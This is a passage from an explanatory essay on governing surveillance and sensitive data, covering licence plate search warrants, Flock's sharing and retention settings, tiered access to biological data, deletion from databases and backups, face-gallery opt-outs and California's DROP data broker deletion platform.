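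If police need a warrant to search a database, a judge who doesn't work for them must approve the search. A Colorado bill, SB26-070, would have let police search licence plate data without a warrant for 72 hours after they learned of a crime and required one after that, according to Denver7. In a statement quoted by Vail Daily, police chiefs objected that a warrant can take days and that cases such as sexual assault and organised car theft unfold slowly. The sponsors dropped the bill on 29 April 2026, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which had supported it.

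The chiefs' objection is strongest for a missing child and weakest for old records, which will still be there after a judge has reviewed an application. Flock's own analysis found that over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week, so requiring a warrant only after seven days would not affect most of those searches. Judges approve most applications, but an officer must name a crime to apply, and few officers would invent one before a judge to track an ex-wife.

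Each of these controls also needs a penalty for violating it. San Jose fired its officer, but prosecutors did not charge him, partly because California's law on unauthorised searches doesn't cover plate data. Washington and Virginia have made deliberate misuse a crime.

### How far one search can reach

When police in Beaumont, Texas, looked for two vehicles in connection with a protest, their searches reached 1,774 camera networks. Agencies often share their data nationally, so an officer can follow a car across the country as easily as across town. Flock's new offence filter would let a city open its cameras to other agencies for stolen cars and violent crimes but not for immigration enforcement. The filter depends on the searching officer picking the right offence from the list, so an officer could get around it by giving a false reason.

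Sharing less by default is more reliable. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) requires the company to block sharing with unauthorised agencies by default and forbids it to change that setting without the agency's knowledge or consent. Connecticut forbids bulk or automatic access and requires a documented request for a specific case. It also requires a warrant from most agencies outside Connecticut and its neighbouring states. A smaller face gallery also produces fewer false matches because it holds fewer templates.

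Caps on the number of searches mainly protect against copying. At Clearview's limit of 120 pictures per search, downloading 60 billion pictures through the search page would take at least 500 million searches. A user limited to 1,000 searches a day would need almost 1,400 years. A stalker needs only one search, though limiting repeated searches for the same person would help more against stalking than a general cap. As explained earlier, an operator that hides queries from itself can't apply such a limit.

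Contracts matter most for controlling sales of data and government orders to hand it over. Connecticut requires contracts that forbid the company to sell plate data or give it to outsiders, except under a warrant or court order. Virginia requires contracts in which the company promises to tell the police agency at once about any subpoena, unless the law forbids it, so the agency has time to object. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* reports that in July 2026 the Los Angeles police said they wouldn't renew their contract because its terms gave Flock ownership of the data. Flock maintains that its customers own the data and that its contracts had confused people. The Record also reports that more than 90 cities and counties ended their contracts that August alone. Ending a contract stops new scans, but the city still has to make sure the old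 ones are deleted.

### Tiered access to biological data

Dangerous scientific data raises the same questions about access. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes "biosecurity data levels", under which most biological data would stay open and access would become stricter as the danger rises. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), which compares it to the rules for sensitive health records. Data would be restricted if it would materially increase the potential for misuse. The main concern is datasets that link viruses' genes to their behavior, because an AI model trained on them might learn to design more dangerous viruses.

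The removal test supports this approach, since a model can't repeat laboratory measurements. Restricting data that is already public achieves much less, so the best targets are unreleased datasets. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, likewise recommends managing access to the very large datasets that researchers will produce in the coming years.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would apply tiers to the tools instead of the data. It proposes risk levels for tools, criteria for legitimate users, and ways to verify identity. For example, a low-risk tool might need only an account, while a high-risk one might need a confirmed employer and a research purpose. These checks would stop an anonymous stranger but would do less to stop a qualified scientist with a bad purpose. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher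 sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he would probably have passed such checks. Letting approved users analyse data on a secure server without downloading it would at least stop them taking a copy.

A University of Virginia researcher who admires both proposals asks in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) what would have happened if the data levels had existed in early 2020. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January that year, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. A two-week identity check then could have led to many deaths. The genome alone might well have stayed open under the proposal, but measurements of how mutations affect the virus might not have, and vaccine developers needed those too. Approving laboratories in advance, with a rule for releasing data in an emergency, would reduce the delay.

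Yassif considers it an open question how broad the controls need to be. If they cover only viruses that infect humans, a model might learn much of the same biology from animal viruses. If they cover all viruses, they would burden many researchers whose work is harmless.

### How long to keep records

The amount of data in Flock's network depends heavily on how long its customers keep it. At 20 billion scans a month, and if every agency used the same limit, the index would hold:

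| Limit | Where it comes from | Scans in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Wyoming bill | 1.4 million |
| 7 days | Flock's default since August 2026 | 4.7 billion |
| 21 days | Laws in Virginia, Washington and Connecticut | 14 billion |
| 30 days | Missouri order and Flock's old default | 20 billion |
| 1 year | Longest period Flock allows, with official approval | 243 billion |

The Wyoming bill, which lawmakers considered in the autumn of 2026, would let the system keep records of passing cars for only three minutes. That is long enough to check a car against a list of stolen ones and alert the police. It leaves almost nothing to search afterwards, so an officer who wanted to know where his ex-wife had been last Tuesday would find no record.

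Police departments want to be able to search older records. Axios' *Washington eyes limits on license plate data* (2026) reports that the chief in Redmond, Washington, argued that three days would have no investigative value. Flock's figure suggests that a week covers most searches without a full plate, but it measures when officers search, not whether those searches solve crimes. The remaining tenth may include some of the most serious cases. Agencies could settle the argument by publishing how old the useful records were in cases that ended in an arrest.

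Flock's shorter default retention period may change less than it seems to, because existing customers keep their current one. Its new "Evidence Mode" also lets detectives save data for longer. The ACLU considers this reasonable if it saves only likely evidence in a specific case. If it saved everything an officer searched, the exception could undo the limit. Even a strict limit doesn't stop an intruder who stays in the system from copying a seven-day index every week and collecting a full year of scans.

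### Getting rid of every copy

Virginia's law requires the police to destroy old scans so that neither they nor the company can recover them. Many vector databases would fail that standard because their normal delete function only hides an entry, as *Ghost Vectors* showed for ChromaDB. To remove the entry permanently, the operator has to rebuild the index and then destroy the old file. Rebuilding a large index after every deletion request would be slow, so a practical system hides the entry immediately and rebuilds on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a week.

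Backups add to the delay:

longest time a record survives = retention limit + time until the next rebuild + age of the oldest backup

With a 21-day limit, weekly rebuilds and backups kept for 90 days, a record can survive for 118 days. Restoring a backup after a breakdown also restores deleted entries, so the operator needs a separate list of deletions to reapply each time.

A good way to delete data with a fixed retention limit is to encrypt each day's records with a different key and destroy the key when the limit expires. This makes every copy of that day's records unreadable, including backups, unless someone also backed up the key. The method works less well for removing one person from a face gallery, because that person's pictures arrived on many different days and share their keys with millions of others.

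None of these methods affects copies that have left the system, such as a spreadsheet on a detective's laptop or a profile assembled from search results. Washington requires agencies to record every export and keep those records for two years, so there is at least a list of people to ask about copies. Derived data needs the same attention, which is why the Everalbum order listed face embeddings separately from photographs.

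### Opting out of a face gallery

A person who doesn't want to appear in a face search can ask the operator to remove them. PimEyes accepts requests from the public and asks for an identity document with most of the details covered. Clearview offers removal mainly to residents of US states whose laws or legal settlements require it. Both companies also require a photograph, so people have to submit another picture of their face to be removed.

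The request for a photograph has a practical purpose. Suppose the operator deletes every template of a woman named Sara and keeps nothing. The next time its scraper visits her employer's website, it finds her picture and adds her again. To prevent this, the operator has to keep a template of Sara's face on a list of people who have opted out, and compare every new face with that list.

The comparison will also miss some pictures. If it recognises 95% of new photographs of Sara and 40 appear online over the next few years, two will get through on average. A stalker needs only one that is clear enough and has a link to her name, and the chance that at least one picture gets through is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. This calculation treats the misses as independent, though in practice they will mostly be blurry or badly lit pictures.

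A looser threshold would catch more pictures of Sara, but also more pictures of strangers. With 100,000 people on the list and a false match rate of one in ten million, the operator would wrongly discard about 1% of all other faces. Clearview would lose 600 million pictures this way, so it has a commercial reason to keep the threshold strict.

An operator can instead leave the gallery alone and check each query against the list. If someone uploads a picture of Sara, the search returns nothing. This works even if photographs of her were added to the gallery unnoticed, as long as the query is a good picture. But her templates remain in the index, so a thief, an insider or a new owner could still find her, and the operator could start showing her again at any time. The safest arrangement is to delete what the operator can and block queries for the rest.

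The list of people who have opted out is sensitive, because it probably includes many stalking victims and others with good reasons to hide. It should hold no names and be used only to honor opt-outs. Since that only requires checking whether a face is on the list, the secret sharing that World uses to check irises would suit it well.

Some operators could keep a list of blocked web addresses, which needs no template. The list would keep Sara's staff photograph out of the gallery, but only until another site copied the picture.

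### California's deletion system

Asking companies one by one to delete data is tedious, and most people don't know which companies hold their data. California has tried to solve this for data brokers, businesses that sell personal information they didn't get directly from the people concerned. Its privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) in January 2026. One request takes less than ten minutes and goes to over 600 brokers. By July, more than 325,000 people had signed up, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). That is a good start for a new service, but it is less than 1% of Californians.

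Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and act on them within 90 days. The system sends brokers hashes of details such as e-mail addresses, instead of the details themselves. Each broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches. If any one identifier matches, the broker must delete the person's whole record, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The broker then reports one of four outcomes: deleted, exempt, opted out of future sales, or not found.

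California handles re-collection in the same way as for faces, by requiring brokers to keep a list of people whose data they may not collect or sell again. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* reports that brokers don't have to delete information that the government has made public. A home address in a public record may therefore stay on sale.

Many "not found" results could be failed deletions. If Sara gives DROP her current e-mail address and a broker has only an old one, the hashes won't match and the broker will keep her record. CalPrivacy recommends adding optional details, such as a phone's advertising ID or a car's identification number, but this gives the state more information in order to remove it elsewhere. The agency plans to review how brokers handled the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion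 Platform Goes Live*. The share of requests that ended in "not found" will be the most useful number to publish.

DROP couldn't easily include face galleries, even if every face search company registered as a broker. An e-mail address always produces the same hash, but two photographs of one person produce slightly different templates, and the hashes of those templates are unrelated. The state would have to send each company unhashed templates to compare with its pictures. If 325,000 people signed up, hundreds of companies would each receive a file of about 666 megabytes containing the face templates of people who had asked for their data to be deleted. The state could avoid this by keeping the templates and doing the comparison itself, but every company would then have to send the government each face it collected.
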